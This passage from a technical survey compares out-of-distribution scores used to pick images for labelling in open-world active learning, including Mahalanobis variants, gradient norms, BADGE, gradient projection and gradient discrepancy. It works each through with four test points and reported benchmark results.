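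- **A diagonal covariance** keeps only the variance of each feature. With 768 features this means estimating 768 numbers instead of 295,296, but it discards the correlations. In the earlier two-feature example, both images would have a squared distance of 2. The inverse still doesn't exist if some feature is constant within every labelled class.
- **Dimension reduction** keeps only the directions in which features vary most and computes the distance there. Finding these directions needs no labels, so the whole pool can supply them. The number of directions must be no more than n − K, and the distance ignores any difference outside them.

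The choice of α strongly affects the distance. For example, with 768 features, a covariance matrix of rank 176 and α = 0.1, a displacement in a direction where the labelled features don't vary counts about 40 times as much as the same displacement in an average direction where they do. With α = 0.5, it counts about five times as much. Ledoit and Wolf's formula picks α from the data, and *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) uses it for the features of an object detector. The formula minimises the expected error in the covariance matrix, so the α it picks may not give the best ranking of a pool.

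Talur and colleagues compared these estimates using five labelled examples per class. The table gives the AUROC, in percent:

| Score | 3 classes, 15 labels | 12 classes, 60 labels | 150 classes, 750 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance with pseudoinverse | 71.4 | 85.1 | 94.3 |
| Distance with diagonal covariance | 94.8 | 93.9 | 94.4 |
| Distance with shrinkage, α = 0.1 | 94.9 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| Energy | 93.4 | 93.9 | 95.0 |

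Either repair makes the distance usable when labels are scarce, but neither makes it clearly better than energy. With 15 or 60 labels, results varied by about three points between runs, which is more than the difference between the distance and energy. Talur and colleagues also measured deviations from the overall mean rather than from the class means, so their covariance can have rank up to n − 1, but it mixes differences between classes with variation within them.

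If a class has only one labelled image, that image is the class mean. The class adds nothing to the covariance, so its distances depend entirely on the spread of the other classes. Its mean is also unreliable. Even if the covariance is known exactly, a new image's average squared distance from the estimated mean of its own class is d(1 + 1/m), for d features and m labelled images. This is 2d with one label and 1.1d with ten. The score therefore tends to favour images from classes with few labels, which may help the classifier learn those classes but can also use up labels that might have found new classes.

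*CÆNL* (Alqithami, 2026) computes the Mahalanobis distance to the predicted class with a diagonal covariance, and requires at least two labelled images in every class. A labelling loop that is still discovering classes can rarely meet that condition. The paper also cautions that distance from a class centre does not automatically measure epistemic uncertainty.

Late in training, the features of labelled images tend to contract around their class means, an effect known as neural collapse. If the features of pool images contract less, the covariance estimated from the labelled images is too small for the pool, and ordinary images of known classes get large distances.

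### Uninformative features and relative distance

The distance adds up contributions from every feature, including those unrelated to class. Suppose each test point had 510 more features that scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1 in every class. A familiar image's squared distance would then be about 512, give or take 32. D's would rise from 16 to about 526, which is within that range, so D would no longer stand out.

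Ren and colleagues found a similar effect in a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 images as the OOD set. Familiar and unfamiliar images differed in the 120 directions with the most variance, while the remaining directions contributed a large part of the distance without separating them. Their relative Mahalanobis distance removes this contribution by subtracting the squared distance to a second Gaussian, fitted to all the labelled images regardless of class. A feature that has the same distribution in every class contributes almost equally to both distances, so its contribution mostly cancels.

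This raised AUROC from 74.9% to 81.0% on that test, but only from 88.5% to 89.7% when the two datasets were swapped. The benefit also depends on how the network was trained. For one pretrained image model, relative distance raised AUROC from 67.2% to 79.9% before fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 but lowered it from 94.4% to 93.1% afterwards. Relative distance may therefore suit labeling loops that freeze the pretrained features better than loops that retrain them, although Ren and colleagues fine-tuned on full datasets rather than on a few hundred labels.

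Subtracting the second distance can move an image that is far from every class down the labelling order. In the test example, the Gaussian for all classes together has its mean at the origin and a variance of 3 in each direction, so the score becomes the squared distance minus |h|²/3. The scores of A, B, C and D are −1.3, 2.7, 3.6 and 4.0, so D still comes first, just ahead of C. A point at (5, 0), further from class 1 than 99% of that class's images, scores 0.7 and would be labelled after B and C.

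### Feature length and Mahalanobis++

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, traced another weakness to the length of the feature vector. In several networks, the length varied far more, both within and between classes, than it would if the classes were Gaussian with a shared covariance. In one of these networks, images with short feature vectors had small distances whether or not they were familiar. Plain black images can produce very short vectors, so the score can fail to flag them as unfamiliar.

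In the example with 510 extra features, an image whose features are all zero has a squared distance of only 4 from the nearest class mean, far below the 512 of a typical familiar image. A detector that flags only large distances would rate it as extremely familiar.

Müller and Hein's remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing the means, covariance and distances. This lowered average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9% across 44 ImageNet networks and five sets of OOD images, and it helped all but three networks. Two of those three already had feature lengths close to what the Gaussian assumption predicts. Relative distance gave 41.8% without normalisation and 38.9% with it.

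Normalisation removes the differences in length that made the distance select D. A, C and D all become (1, 0) and get the same score, and B, which points between two classes, is chosen for labelling first. Normalisation still improves detection, which suggests that in these networks the direction of the feature vector is usually a better indicator of unfamiliarity than its length.

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance for each input, because outlying training features can distort a fixed estimate. A labelling loop may be especially prone to this distortion, since it deliberately adds distant images to a small labelled set. One outlier in a class with few labels can inflate the variance in its direction and so lower the Mahalanobis distance of similar pool images in the next round.

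### Nearest-neighbour distance and core-set selection

Nearest-neighbour distance measures how far an image is from the closest labelled image rather than from a class mean. It needs no covariance and works with a single label per class or with classes that form several clusters. For example, the mean of a class containing black cats and white cats may fall between the two groups, where there are no images. The Mahalanobis distance is smallest there, while the nearest-neighbour distance is large.

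Zhan and colleagues chose the Mahalanobis distance partly because comparing every pool image with every labelled image takes a lot of computation, whereas the class means summarise the labelled set. Schmidt and colleagues, who use nearest-neighbour distances, reduce the computation by keeping a representative 10% of each class for comparison. With 250 labels in 74 classes, the saving is small.

In Müller and Hein's ImageNet comparison, nearest-neighbour distance had an average FPR95 of 48.9%, worse than the Mahalanobis distance with or without normalisation. The covariance could be estimated from more than a million labelled images, so the result is weak evidence for how the two distances compare in a labelling loop with only a few hundred.

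Core-set selection also uses distances to the nearest labelled image, but it chooses a batch rather than scoring images independently. Its usual greedy version picks the image furthest from its nearest labelled image, counts it as labelled, and recomputes the distances before picking the next. If the pool held ten near-copies of D, core-set selection would pick one and then pick other images, whereas ranking by Mahalanobis distance would put all ten at the top.

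Schmidt and colleagues also tested core-set as a detector. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC for similar OOD images was 90.3%, almost the same as the 90.6% of a standard nearest-neighbour detector, but on CIFAR-100, it was 75.7%, compared with 80.2% for the nearest-neighbour detector.

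## Gradient norm

Gradient norm is the size of the gradient that training on an image would produce. It combines the classifier's probabilities with the feature vector. The gradient depends on a target, which is the set of probabilities the classifier should have given. Because a pool image has no label, researchers choose the target in one of two ways. Both scores are called "gradient norm", but images worth labelling score low on one and high on the other.

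### Uniform target and predicted label

Write the target as a set of probabilities t_1, …, t_K. An ordinary label sets one of them to 1 and the rest to 0. With any other target, the cross-entropy loss is the average of the losses for the individual labels, weighted by the target. Averaging the final-layer gradients for those labels in the same way gives, for the weights of class k,

(p_k − t_k) h.

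Every entry of the final layer's gradient is therefore one number from the probabilities times one feature, and the norm splits into two factors. For the L1 norm, which adds up absolute values,

norm = (|h_1| + … + |h_d|) × (|p_1 − t_1| + … + |p_K − t_K|).

The gradient norm is the product of the size of the feature vector and the distance between the probabilities and the target. The L2 norm (Euclidean length) also factors this way.

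Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, set every t_k to 1/K and use the L1 norm. They call the score GradNorm, but "uniform-target gradient norm" is a clearer name. The distance factor is zero when all classes are equally likely and largest when one class has all the probability. Familiar images tend to have confident predictions and long feature vectors, so they score high, and the images to label are those with the lowest scores.

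Ash and colleagues instead set t_k to 1 for the predicted label. With the L1 norm, the distance factor is then 2(1 − p_max), where p_max is the largest probability. This predicted-label gradient norm is high for uncertain images, so the highest-scoring images are the ones to label.

Both scores give uncertain images priority for labelling, but feature size affects that priority in opposite ways. If two images have the same probabilities, the score with the uniform target ranks the one with the shorter feature vector higher, while the score with the predicted label ranks the one with the longer vector higher. When only one class has a probability above 1/K, the two L1 norms add up to 2(1 − 1/K) times the feature size, so both scores rank images with equally large features in the same order.

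The two scores also treat ties differently. With 1,000 classes, the uniform-target distance factor is 1.996 for an image whose probability is split evenly between two classes and 1.998 for a completely confident prediction. The values are nearly equal because both predictions are far from uniform. With the predicted label as the target, the factors are 1 and 0, respectively.

### The four test points

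The table gives the uniform-target norm (L1) and the predicted-label norm (L2, as Ash and colleagues define it).

| Point | Feature size (L1) | Uniform target | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2.65 | 0.01 |
| B | 1.37 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| D | 6 | 8.0 | 0.0000002 |

For C, the probabilities differ from a third by 0.070, 0.035 and 0.035, which add up to 0.139. Multiplying by the feature size of 0.1 gives 0.014.

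With the uniform target, the images are selected in the order C, B, A, D, the same as with energy. With the predicted label, the order is B, C, A, D. B comes before C because C's feature vector is only a tenth as long, even though C's probabilities are slightly further from its predicted label (0.73 against 0.71). Mistakenly sorting the uniform-target scores from highest to lowest would mean labeling D and A first, the two images with the most confident predictions.

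Adding the same vector to every class's weights, which reversed the order that energy gave, leaves both gradient norms unchanged because they depend only on the probabilities and the features. But the norms depend on the scale of the features. Multiplying one feature by ten and dividing its weights by ten would change the gradient norms but not the logits or the Mahalanobis distance.

### Expected gradient length

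Another way to handle the missing label is to try them all. Expected gradient length computes the norm for each possible label and averages the norms, weighting each label by the classifier's own probability for it. With the L1 norm, label y gives 2(1 − p_y) times the feature size, so the average is

2 × (|h_1| + … + |h_d|) × (p_1(1 − p_1) + … + p_K(1 − p_K)).

The scores of A, B, C and D are 0.04, 1.43, 0.13 and almost zero, so the labelling order is the same as for the predicted label.

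The norm has to be taken before averaging over the labels. Averaging the gradients first gives exactly zero for every image, because the average for class k is p_k − p_k.

The predicted label gives the smallest norm of any label. Ash and colleagues prove this from the squared L2 norm for label y,

|h|² × (p_1² + … + p_K² + 1 − 2p_y),

which is smallest when p_y is largest. The predicted-label norm is therefore a lower bound on the norm that the true label would give, and the bound can be very loose. If somebody labelled A and found that it belonged to class 2, its gradient norm would be 2.8, more than 200 times its score. Images that the classifier gets confidently wrong thus come near the bottom of the labelling order. The bound also covers only the classes that the network already has an output for, so it does not apply to an image from an undiscovered class.

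### Detecting unfamiliar images

Lee and AlRegib (2020), in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, proposed using gradients for detection before Huang and colleagues did. They expected larger gradients for unfamiliar images, the opposite of what Huang and colleagues later reported, reasoning that a network needs larger changes to accommodate such images. They compute the loss against a target that marks every class as correct, and measure its gradient in every layer. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the gradients were larger for photographs than for digits.

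Lee and AlRegib's detector reached an AUROC of 99.8% for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers. But they fed the gradient sizes to a small second network, which they trained on both familiar and unfamiliar images. A labelling loop meant to find undiscovered classes has no unfamiliar images to train on. Huang and colleagues repeated the method with random noise in place of the unfamiliar images. This version had an FPR95 of 70% on ImageNet, compared with 55% for the uniform-target norm.

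Huang and colleagues tested their score on a network trained on ImageNet, with photographs of plants and animals, scenes and textures as the OOD images. The table gives FPR95 averaged over four OOD sets, in percent:

| Score | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Uniform-target norm, final layer, L1 | 54.7 |
| Uniform-target norm, all layers, L1 | 69.4 |
| Uniform-target norm, final layer, L2 | 76.8 |
| Feature size alone | 71.0 |
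| Distance from uniform alone | 73.2 |
| Energy | 71.0 |
| Largest softmax probability | 77.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 81.7 |

The gradient of the final layer alone worked better than the gradient of the whole network and is faster to compute. Neither factor alone did better than energy, but their product did. The choice of norm mattered as much as the choice of score, since the uniform-target norm was no better than the largest softmax probability when computed with L2 instead of L1.

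The uniform target also worked much better than the predicted label. On one set of scene photographs, its FPR95 was 46%, while the predicted-label norm accepted about 94% of the unfamiliar images, close to the 95% expected from random guessing. Based on the factorisation, the likely reason is that unfamiliar images tend to have less confident predictions, which raise the predicted-label norm, and shorter feature vectors, which lower it. With a uniform target, both effects lower the norm.

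Later tests were less favourable. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 detection methods under the same conditions. On CIFAR-10, the uniform-target norm had an AUROC of 55% for OOD images that resembled the training data and 58% for very different ones, compared with 88% and 91% for energy. Random guessing gives 50%. On ImageNet, the norm was slightly better than energy for the very different images (90.3% against 89.5%) and worse for the similar ones (73.0% against 75.9%).

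Huang and colleagues had reported an average AUROC of 93% on CIFAR-10, using a different network and partly different OOD images. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the largest softmax probability alone reached 88% and 91%, and with ten classes the distance from the uniform distribution ranks images in much the same order. So multiplying by feature size must have caused most of the gradient norm's poor result, probably because unfamiliar images did not have shorter feature vectors in that network.

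*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores and identified those statistically tied for best in each setting. The uniform-target norm was seldom among them, but it was for a vision transformer fine-tuned on small ImageNet images when the OOD images were very different from the training images. This is somewhat encouraging for labelling loops like that of Xie and colleagues, who also fine-tune a vision transformer, though on far fewer labels.

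Whether out-of-distribution images have larger or smaller gradients than in-distribution ones can depend on which parameters the gradient is taken with respect to. *Open Set Domain Adaptation with Vision-language models via Gradient-aware Separation* (2025) used CLIP, a network that matches images to text, and trained only the text prompts that describe the classes. Images of unknown classes had larger gradients with respect to those prompts than images of known classes.

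### Whether the gradient adds anything

The final layer's gradient norm is exactly feature size times a distance between probabilities, so you can calculate it without computing a gradient. *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022) examines whether gradients contribute anything to detection beyond those two factors.

Igoe and colleagues first compared seven gradient scores, each computed for the final layer and for the whole network. They used networks trained on handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10, with each dataset in turn as the OOD set for the others. The uniform-target norm averaged an AUROC of 90.6% for the final layer and 89.2% for all layers, and expected gradient length averaged about 92.5% for both. But the distance from uniform alone, without feature size or gradients, reached 93.5%. These differences are small compared with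 the variation between pairs of datasets, so they show that gradients were unnecessary here rather than harmful.

One of the seven scores averages the gradients over the classifier's predicted probabilities before taking the norm. Because of the cancellation above, this score should be zero for every image. Its reported AUROC of 73% to 74% can only come from rounding errors, unless the code differed from the printed formula.

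On ImageNet, feature size did help. Using the same network as Huang and colleagues, Igoe and colleagues combined it with several functions of the output:

| Function of the output | AUROC alone | AUROC times feature size |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Distance from uniform | 81.6 | 86.4 |
| Energy, with the sign reversed | 82.7 | 87.9 |

The uniform-target norm is the distance from uniform multiplied by feature size. Energy multiplied by feature size beat it on all four OOD sets, although no gradient gives that formula. Expected gradient length had an AUROC of only 69%, as expected for a score whose two factors have opposite effects.

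They also tested the idea that gradients measure how much a network would have to change its feature extractor. A network can fit a single image to a uniform target without better features, because it only has to change its output for that image. They therefore added one labelled training image from each class to the loss, so that a good fit would require a working classifier. If this were right, the gradient of the whole network should then have done better than that of the final layer, but its AUROC was 78.7%, against 92.5% for the final layer.

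The features and probabilities completely determine the final-layer gradient norm, so it adds no information beyond them. The experiments are needed only for the earlier layers, whose gradients don't factorise so simply. They show that the norms of these gradients usually add little and sometimes make detection worse. The experiments don't test the gradient's direction, which gradient projection uses.

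### The definition in *Deep Active Learning in the Open World*

Xie and colleagues define their score as the L2 norm of the gradient of "the loss" with respect to the model's parameters, but they don't specify the target or the sign. They treat a high score as a sign of an unfamiliar image and describe the score as a measure of uncertainty, both of which fit using the predicted label as the target. But they credit the score to Huang and colleagues, who take the L1 norm of the final layer's gradient with a uniform target. With a uniform target and no change of sign, the printed formula would select D and A first. The paper therefore doesn't make clear which gradient norm produced its labelling results.

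### Gradient norm and test loss

Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Active Learning via Improving Test Performance*, try to connect gradient norm directly to the classifier's loss on test images. They start from the influence function, a formula that estimates how the loss on a test image would change if one image were missing from the training set:

(1/n) × (gradient of the test image)ᵀ M⁻¹ (gradient of the training image),

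where n is the number of training images and M is the average matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Adding this up over the test set gives the total effect of the training image. The size of that effect is at most

(1/n) × (norm of the training image's gradient) × C,

where C collects everything that involves the test images. Wang and colleagues treat C as the same for every candidate and conclude that people should label the images with the largest gradient norms.

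The argument assumes, among other things, that M is positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction. It also assumes that the current model can be used in place of the next one, which doesn't exist when the labels are chosen. In support of this substitution, Wang and colleagues found that at least 90% of the selected images had a smaller gradient after retraining.

A more basic problem is that the bound limits only the size of an image's effect on the test loss. An image with a small gradient can't change the loss much, but one with a large gradient may lower it, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on the gradient's direction. Wang and colleagues raise a similar objection to earlier work that chose images by how much they would change the model, since an outlier can change the model a lot without improving test performance. Their own bound doesn't exclude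 outliers either.

Because the true label is missing, they substitute either the average cross-entropy over all labels, weighted by the classifier's probabilities, or the softmax entropy. Both losses equal −(p_1 ln p_1 + … + p_K ln p_K), so the two versions should select the same images. The small differences in their reported results must come from chance or from details of the code.

The slope of the entropy S with respect to z_k is −p_k(ln p_k + S), which is zero both when one class has all the probability and when every class is equally likely. The L2 norms of the final layer's gradient are 0.07 for A, 0.09 for B, 0.01 for C and almost zero for D. A, a typical image of class 1, therefore scores nearly as high as B, a perfect tie between two classes, and well above C. An image with exactly equal probabilities for all classes would score zero in every layer, however unfamiliar it was.

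The score nevertheless did well in their experiments. They started with a random 10% of the training images and added 5% each round up to 40%, retraining a standard network each time. On CIFAR-10, the entropy version reached 91.8% accuracy with 12,500 labels. Two methods that train additional networks to choose images needed 2,500 and 5,000 more labels to match it. It also outperformed the other methods on CIFAR-100, house numbers, ImageNet and a set of 101 object categories. The comparison included random choice and core-set selection but not margin or the method of Ash and colleagues, so it doesn't show that the gradient adds anything to simple uncertainty.

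Wang and colleagues also checked their substitute loss by comparing the 2,500 images it selected in each round with the 2,500 that had the largest gradients under the true labels. The substitute was least reliable when the fewest images were labelled. With 10% of the data labelled, the average-loss version found 703 of the 2,500 largest-gradient images, while random choice from their random subset of about 25,000 would have found around 250. With 40% labelled, it found 2,448.

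### BADGE

BADGE (Batch Active learning by Diverse Gradient Embeddings), a method by Ash and colleagues, keeps the whole gradient as a vector to avoid batches of near-identical images. For each pool image, it uses the predicted label as the target, computes (p_k − t_k) h for every class k, and joins the results into one vector. With 100 classes and 512 features, the vector has 51,200 entries. Its magnitude is the predicted-label norm, and its direction depends on the image's features and on how the classifier divides probability among the classes.

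BADGE then picks the batch with k-means++ seeding, a procedure designed to choose starting points for clustering. After the first pick, it draws each further image at random, with a probability proportional to the squared distance between its gradient vector and the nearest one already picked. Two uncertain images with similar features and similar probabilities have nearly the same gradient vector, so picking one makes picking the other unlikely. Images that the model classifies confidently all have short gradient vectors, which are close to each other, so once the batch includes one of these images, the others are unlikely to be picked.

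The test points show both effects. If B is picked first, A, C and D have chances of 34%, 32% and 34% of being picked next, because their vectors are all so short that they lie at almost the same distance from B's. If A is picked next, C has a 96% chance of being third, because D's vector almost coincides with A's. So a typical image of class 1 can use up one label, but a thousand similar images in the pool would not use up many more.

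Ash and colleagues also tried drawing varied batches with a determinantal point process, a more principled method that favours sets of long vectors pointing in different directions. The two methods gave almost equally accurate classifiers, but k-means++ seeding was much faster. It also has no setting for the balance between uncertainty and variety, which is useful in a labelling loop because trying several settings would mean paying for several sets of labels.

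## Gradient projection

Gradient norm ignores the gradient's direction, and BADGE uses direction only to keep a batch varied. Gradient projection includes direction in the score. It finds the one direction along which the pool's gradients are largest overall and projects each image's gradient onto it. People label the images with the largest squared projections.

Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, introduced the score to pick likely OOD images out of unlabelled data, then trained a detector on them. Bai, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback*, use the same score to choose which images people should label.

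### The procedure

1. Train the classifier on the labelled images. Compute the gradient of the loss for each of them, using its true label, and average these gradients.
2. For each pool image i, compute the gradient with the predicted label as the target and subtract the average from step 1. Call the result r_i.
3. Stack these vectors into a matrix with one row per pool image and one column per weight.
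4. Find the matrix's top singular vector v. This is the vector u of length 1 that makes (r_1 · u)² + (r_2 · u)² + … as large as possible.
5. Give image i the score (r_i · v)².

The top singular vector v is the direction along which the squared components of the vectors r_i have the largest sum. If most of the r_i are short and a group of long ones point roughly the same way, v points along that group. A computer can find v by starting with a random direction, multiplying each r_i by its component along that direction, adding the results, rescaling the sum to length 1 and repeating with the new direction.

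Before the formula was used in detection, *Sever* (2018) used it to clean corrupted training sets, on the reasoning that bad examples distort a model when their gradients are large and point in a shared direction. The score doesn't distinguish harmful examples from informative ones. *Sever* removes the highest-scoring examples, whereas Bai and colleagues send them to people for labelling.

Bai and colleagues also consider labelling images that score near a threshold, set so that about 95% of the labelled images score below it. They expect more ambiguous cases there. Another option they consider is mixing these images with the highest-scoring ones. Labelling only the highest-scoring images worked best in their tests.

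### Dependence on the rest of the pool

For the four test points, the average gradient in step 1 is zero because their probabilities are exactly right. Over many labelled images, the true labels match the probabilities on average, so the gradients cancel. Each r_i is then the predicted-label gradient.

B's gradient has length 0.71 and the other three have length at most 0.07, so v points almost exactly along B's. Suppose we add 100 pool images at (−1, 0), on the border between classes 2 and 3, and break the tie in favor of class 2. These images are as ambiguous as B and their gradients are as long as B's, but point in a different direction.

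| Point | Score in the pool of four | Score with 100 images added at (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00003 | almost 0 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| D | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Each added image | – | 0.50 |

B's score falls from 0.50 to 0.03 although neither B nor the classifier has changed. The added images turned v towards their own gradients, and B's gradient has only a small component in that direction. With a batch of 100, B would have been labelled first in the original pool but would not be selected in the larger one. Margin, energy, gradient norm and Mahalanobis distance each give an image the same score whatever else is in the pool.

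The larger group scores higher even when it is not much larger. With 60 images at B and 40 at (−1, 0), the scores are 0.45 and 0.15, and swapping the group sizes swaps the scores. Among images with equally long gradients, common kinds therefore score higher than rare ones, which is a drawback when the aim is to find rare classes. Selecting by this score may also fill a batch mostly with one of several new classes if their gradients point in different directions.

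Du and colleagues describe a variant that could reduce this effect. It computes a separate average gradient and v for each class, using only the pool images predicted to belong to that class. The added images are predicted as class 2 and B as class 1, so the added images would no longer affect B's score.

No choice of v rescues D. A squared projection can't exceed the squared length of the vector, and D's gradient is practically zero.

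### What Du and colleagues prove

The main result compares average scores. Let π be the share of OOD images in the pool, and R the lowest average loss that any allowed setting of the weights reaches on ID data. Let β be the smoothness of the loss, which limits how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. Let ζ be a lower limit on the gap between two average predicted-label gradients, that of ID data and that of the pool. With probability at least 0.9, and apart from error terms that shrink as the data grow,

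- the ID images in the pool have an average score of at most 8βR, and
- the OOD images in the pool have an average score of at least (0.98η²ζ² − 8βR)/π,

where η is a number between 0 and 1 for which (1 − η)²ζ² is larger than 8βR. The proof has three main steps:

1. The squared length of an image's gradient is at most 2β times its loss. A classifier that fits ID data well therefore has small gradients on them, and small gradients have small projections in every direction.
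2. The pool's average gradient differs from that of the labelled data by roughly ζ or more. Along the line joining the two averages, the mean squared projection is at least the square of that gap. By definition, v does at least as well as this line.
3. Since the ID images contribute little, the OOD images must supply the rest. They make up only a share π of the pool, so their average score must be large.

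The proof assumes that the pool is a random mixture of ID and OOD images, the loss is smooth, the weights are bounded, and the predicted label never gives a higher loss than another label (always true for cross-entropy). It also requires the gap ζ to exist for every classifier whose ID loss is below a certain level, and the numbers of labelled and unlabelled images to be large relative to d, the number of weights in the gradient.

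A typical labelling loop is far from meeting the last condition. One error term grows with √(d/n), where n is the number of labelled images. With the 51,200 final-layer weights of the BADGE example and 250 labels, this is about 14, so the bound is almost uninformative.

Dividing by π seems to favour rare OOD images, but the gap ζ also depends on π. The pool's average gradient differs from the ID average by π times D, where D is the distance between the OOD and ID averages. So ζ²/π is at most πD², and the guaranteed score shrinks as OOD images become rarer. Du and colleagues give a condition under which the main error from missed OOD images disappears:

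ζ ≥ 2.011√(8βR) + 1.011√π.

Even if R is zero, D must then be at least 3.2 when 10% of the pool is OOD, and at least 32 when 0.1% is. Du and colleagues report that the condition holds easily in practice. Their experiments used 10% by default.

The ID bound is useful only if R is small, and R is not small when the known classes overlap. The 100 images at (−1, 0), for example, belong to known classes but have large gradients that training cannot remove, so v can point toward ambiguous images instead of OOD ones.

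The score did better in experiments with well-trained classifiers than these objections might suggest. Du and colleagues trained on 25,000 labelled images and mixed pictures of textures into the pool. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, a threshold on the score missed 17% of the textures and wrongly flagged 1.8% of the ID images. With CIFAR-100, where predicted labels are less reliable, it missed 30% and wrongly flagged 3.7%.

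They also trained detectors on the flagged images, using CIFAR-100 and each of five OOD sets in turn. Average FPR95 was 1.9% when gradient projection flagged the images and 23.8% when the uniform-target gradient norm did. Each pool contained OOD images from a single dataset, which suits a method that looks for one shared direction. Using several singular vectors gave similar results.

Bai and colleagues prove a different bound, on the error for images whose appearance has changed. The bound weakens as the gap grows between the average gradient of the original labelled data and that of the newly labelled images. Their score selects images whose gradients differ from the labelled average, which tends to widen this gap. The bound is therefore not a reason to select those images, although Bai and colleagues argue that it agrees with their score.

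### Why the projection is squared

If v maximizes the sum of squared projections, so does −v, because squaring removes the sign. Software may return either one. The table where Xie and colleagues define their scores omits the square, so the ranking depends on the sign. With one sign, the projections of A, B, C and D are 0.005, 0.71, 0.03 and almost 0, and B ranks first. With the other, they are all negative and B ranks last.

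Fixing the sign would not be enough, because without the square, two nearly identical images can end up at opposite ends of the labelling order. This happens when they are close to B, on either side of the border between classes 1 and 2. The classifier predicts class 1 for one and class 2 for the other, so their gradients point in almost opposite directions and their projections are about 0.7 and −0.7. Squaring gives both about 0.5. Haoyue Bai is an author of both papers, so the code behind Xie and colleagues' results may well include the square.

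The version in their table also differs by subtracting the average over the whole dataset and building the matrix from all the data instead of the pool alone. The pool is usually much larger than the labelled set, so this average is close to the pool's own. Subtracting it removes most of the gap between the pool and the labelled images, and Du and colleagues' proof relies on that gap. The top singular vector is then the direction in which gradients vary most, which may still separate a group of OOD images from the rest.

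Xie and colleagues describe the score as the model's sensitivity to small changes in the input, which would require the gradient with respect to the pixels. Bai and colleagues use the gradient with respect to the weights, which measures how training on the image would change the model.

### Directions taken from the labelled data

Other methods take their directions from labelled data, so their scores don't depend on the pool. *GradOrth* (Behpour, Doan and colleagues, 2023) uses the feature vectors of a small random sample of ID images, five or ten per class. It applies a singular value decomposition to these vectors and keeps enough of the top singular vectors to account for 97% of the total squared length. The score for a new image is the L2 norm of the final layer's gradient after projection onto the subspace spanned by those singular vectors. A low score means that the image is unfamiliar,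 so the images with the lowest scores are the ones to label, which is the opposite of the rule for Du and colleagues' score.

Like gradient norm, the score is a product of two factors, but it uses the length of the part of h that lies in the subspace instead of the length of h. The labelled features span the whole plane, so projection leaves h unchanged for all four test points.

Suppose, however, that a third feature is always zero in the labelled images, and a new-class image has h = (0.1, 0, 5). The weights on the third feature are zero, so the image has the same probabilities as C. Its uniform-target L2 norm is 0.43 because h is long, so it looks slightly more familiar than B, whose norm is 0.38. Projection reduces the image's norm to 0.009, so it is labelled before B. GradOrth stops the third feature from making the image look familiar, but doesn't treat the feature as evidence that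 the image is new.

For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Behpour and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 18.6% for gradient projection, compared with 40.3% for the uniform-target gradient norm and 22.7% for the best competing method. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 33.4%, 46.0% and 41.4%. In a labelling loop, the subspace can't have more directions than there are labelled images, so early on it may leave out directions that are important for the known classes.

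Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection*, keep many directions of the gradient instead of reducing it to one number. Because the image has no label, they use the gradient of the energy, which can be computed without one. They rescale this gradient and project it onto either the main directions of the training gradients or the average gradients of the classes. The resulting low-dimensional vector replaces the usual features in existing scores, such as energy or Mahalanobis distance.

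On CIFAR-10, keeping ten main directions left an error of about 60% of the gradient's length, while keeping 200 left about 8%. Wu and colleagues also found that OOD gradients mostly stayed within the ID range along roughly as many leading directions as there are classes, and differed more from ID gradients along the later ones. A method that keeps only the leading directions of the labelled data may therefore discard those most useful for detection.

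On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, using these vectors in place of features lowered the average FPR95 of energy from 57% to 28%. Much of the gain came from one set of scene photographs, where FPR95 fell to 0%. Without that set, the average still fell from 55% to 37%. On another set of scenes, FPR95 rose from 58% to 68%. On three other networks, the average changed by less than four percentage points. For the Mahalanobis distance, FPR95 rose from 82% to 87%.

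*GradPCA* (2025) relies on a related property, that gradients in well-trained networks occupy only a few directions. Networks trained on a few labels per class may not have this property. The method also assumes that ID and OOD images separate in gradient space, and it stores up to one gradient vector per class, which takes a lot of memory when there are many classes.

### Gradient discrepancy

Khosravani and Zilles measure the gradient's whole distance from the labelled data instead of projecting it onto chosen directions. They add a pool image, with its predicted label, to the labelled set, and subtract the image's own gradient from the average gradient of the enlarged set. The length of the difference is the gradient discrepancy, and people label the images with the largest discrepancy.

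If g is the image's gradient and ḡ the average over n labelled images, the enlarged set has the average (nḡ + g)/(n + 1). Subtracting g leaves n(ḡ − g)/(n + 1), so the score is

n/(n + 1) × |g − ḡ|.

The factor in front is the same for every image, so the ranking depends only on the distance between g and ḡ. The square of this distance is the sum of the squared projections of g − ḡ onto a full set of mutually perpendicular directions, and Du and colleagues keep only one of these directions. Adding the 100 images at (−1, 0) therefore doesn't change B's discrepancy.

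When ḡ is zero, as it is for the four test points, gradient discrepancy and the predicted-label gradient norm rank images in the same order, here B, C, A, D. Training pushes the average gradient of the labelled images towards zero, so the two rankings should also be similar for any classifier that fits its labelled images well.

The score was inspired by a bound on test error that Luo and co-authors proved in 2022. Take a training set of n images and a random subset of m of them. With high probability, the expected loss on new data is at most

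a × (loss on the training images outside the subset) + b/(n − m) + c/(n − m) × (sum over training steps of s_t × |G_t − J_t|²).

Here G_t and J_t are the average gradients of the full training set and of the subset at step t, s_t depends on the settings of the training method, and a, b and c don't depend on the gradients. The bound is smaller when the two averages stay close during training.

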